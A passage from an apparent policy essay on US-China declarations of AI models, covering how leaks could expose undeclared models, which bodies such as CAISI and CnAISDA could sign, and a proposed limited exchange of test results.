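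A complete list of models would also make leaks more informative. If an American official learns today that a Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model, that doesn't show that anyone lied, because nobody promised to list it. Suppose China has 15 covered models and declares 12, and American officials independently learn of 4 of the 15. If each model were equally likely to come to light, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the four was missing from the list. The true chance would be lower, because a government would take the most care to hide the models it left out. A single missing model could be an honest mistake, so the governments would need a way to ask questions and correct entries before making accusations.

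Neither country has an obvious signatory. CAISI cannot make American companies submit all their models. Its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, may be no better placed to sign. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it did not seem designed to test models itself and that its exact relationship to the government was unclear. Some of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, do run tests, though Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of those tests. A ministry or the internet regulator would probably have to sign the Chinese declaration for it to carry the state's authority. In the United States, Congress would probably have to make the disclosures compulsory before any official could credibly call the list complete.

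Both governments could gain from even a limited exchange. Beijing could offer the unpublished results of its developers' tests, and Washington could offer a supervised test of one closed model. Each side could start with a model it had already released, so that it would lose little if the exchange failed.
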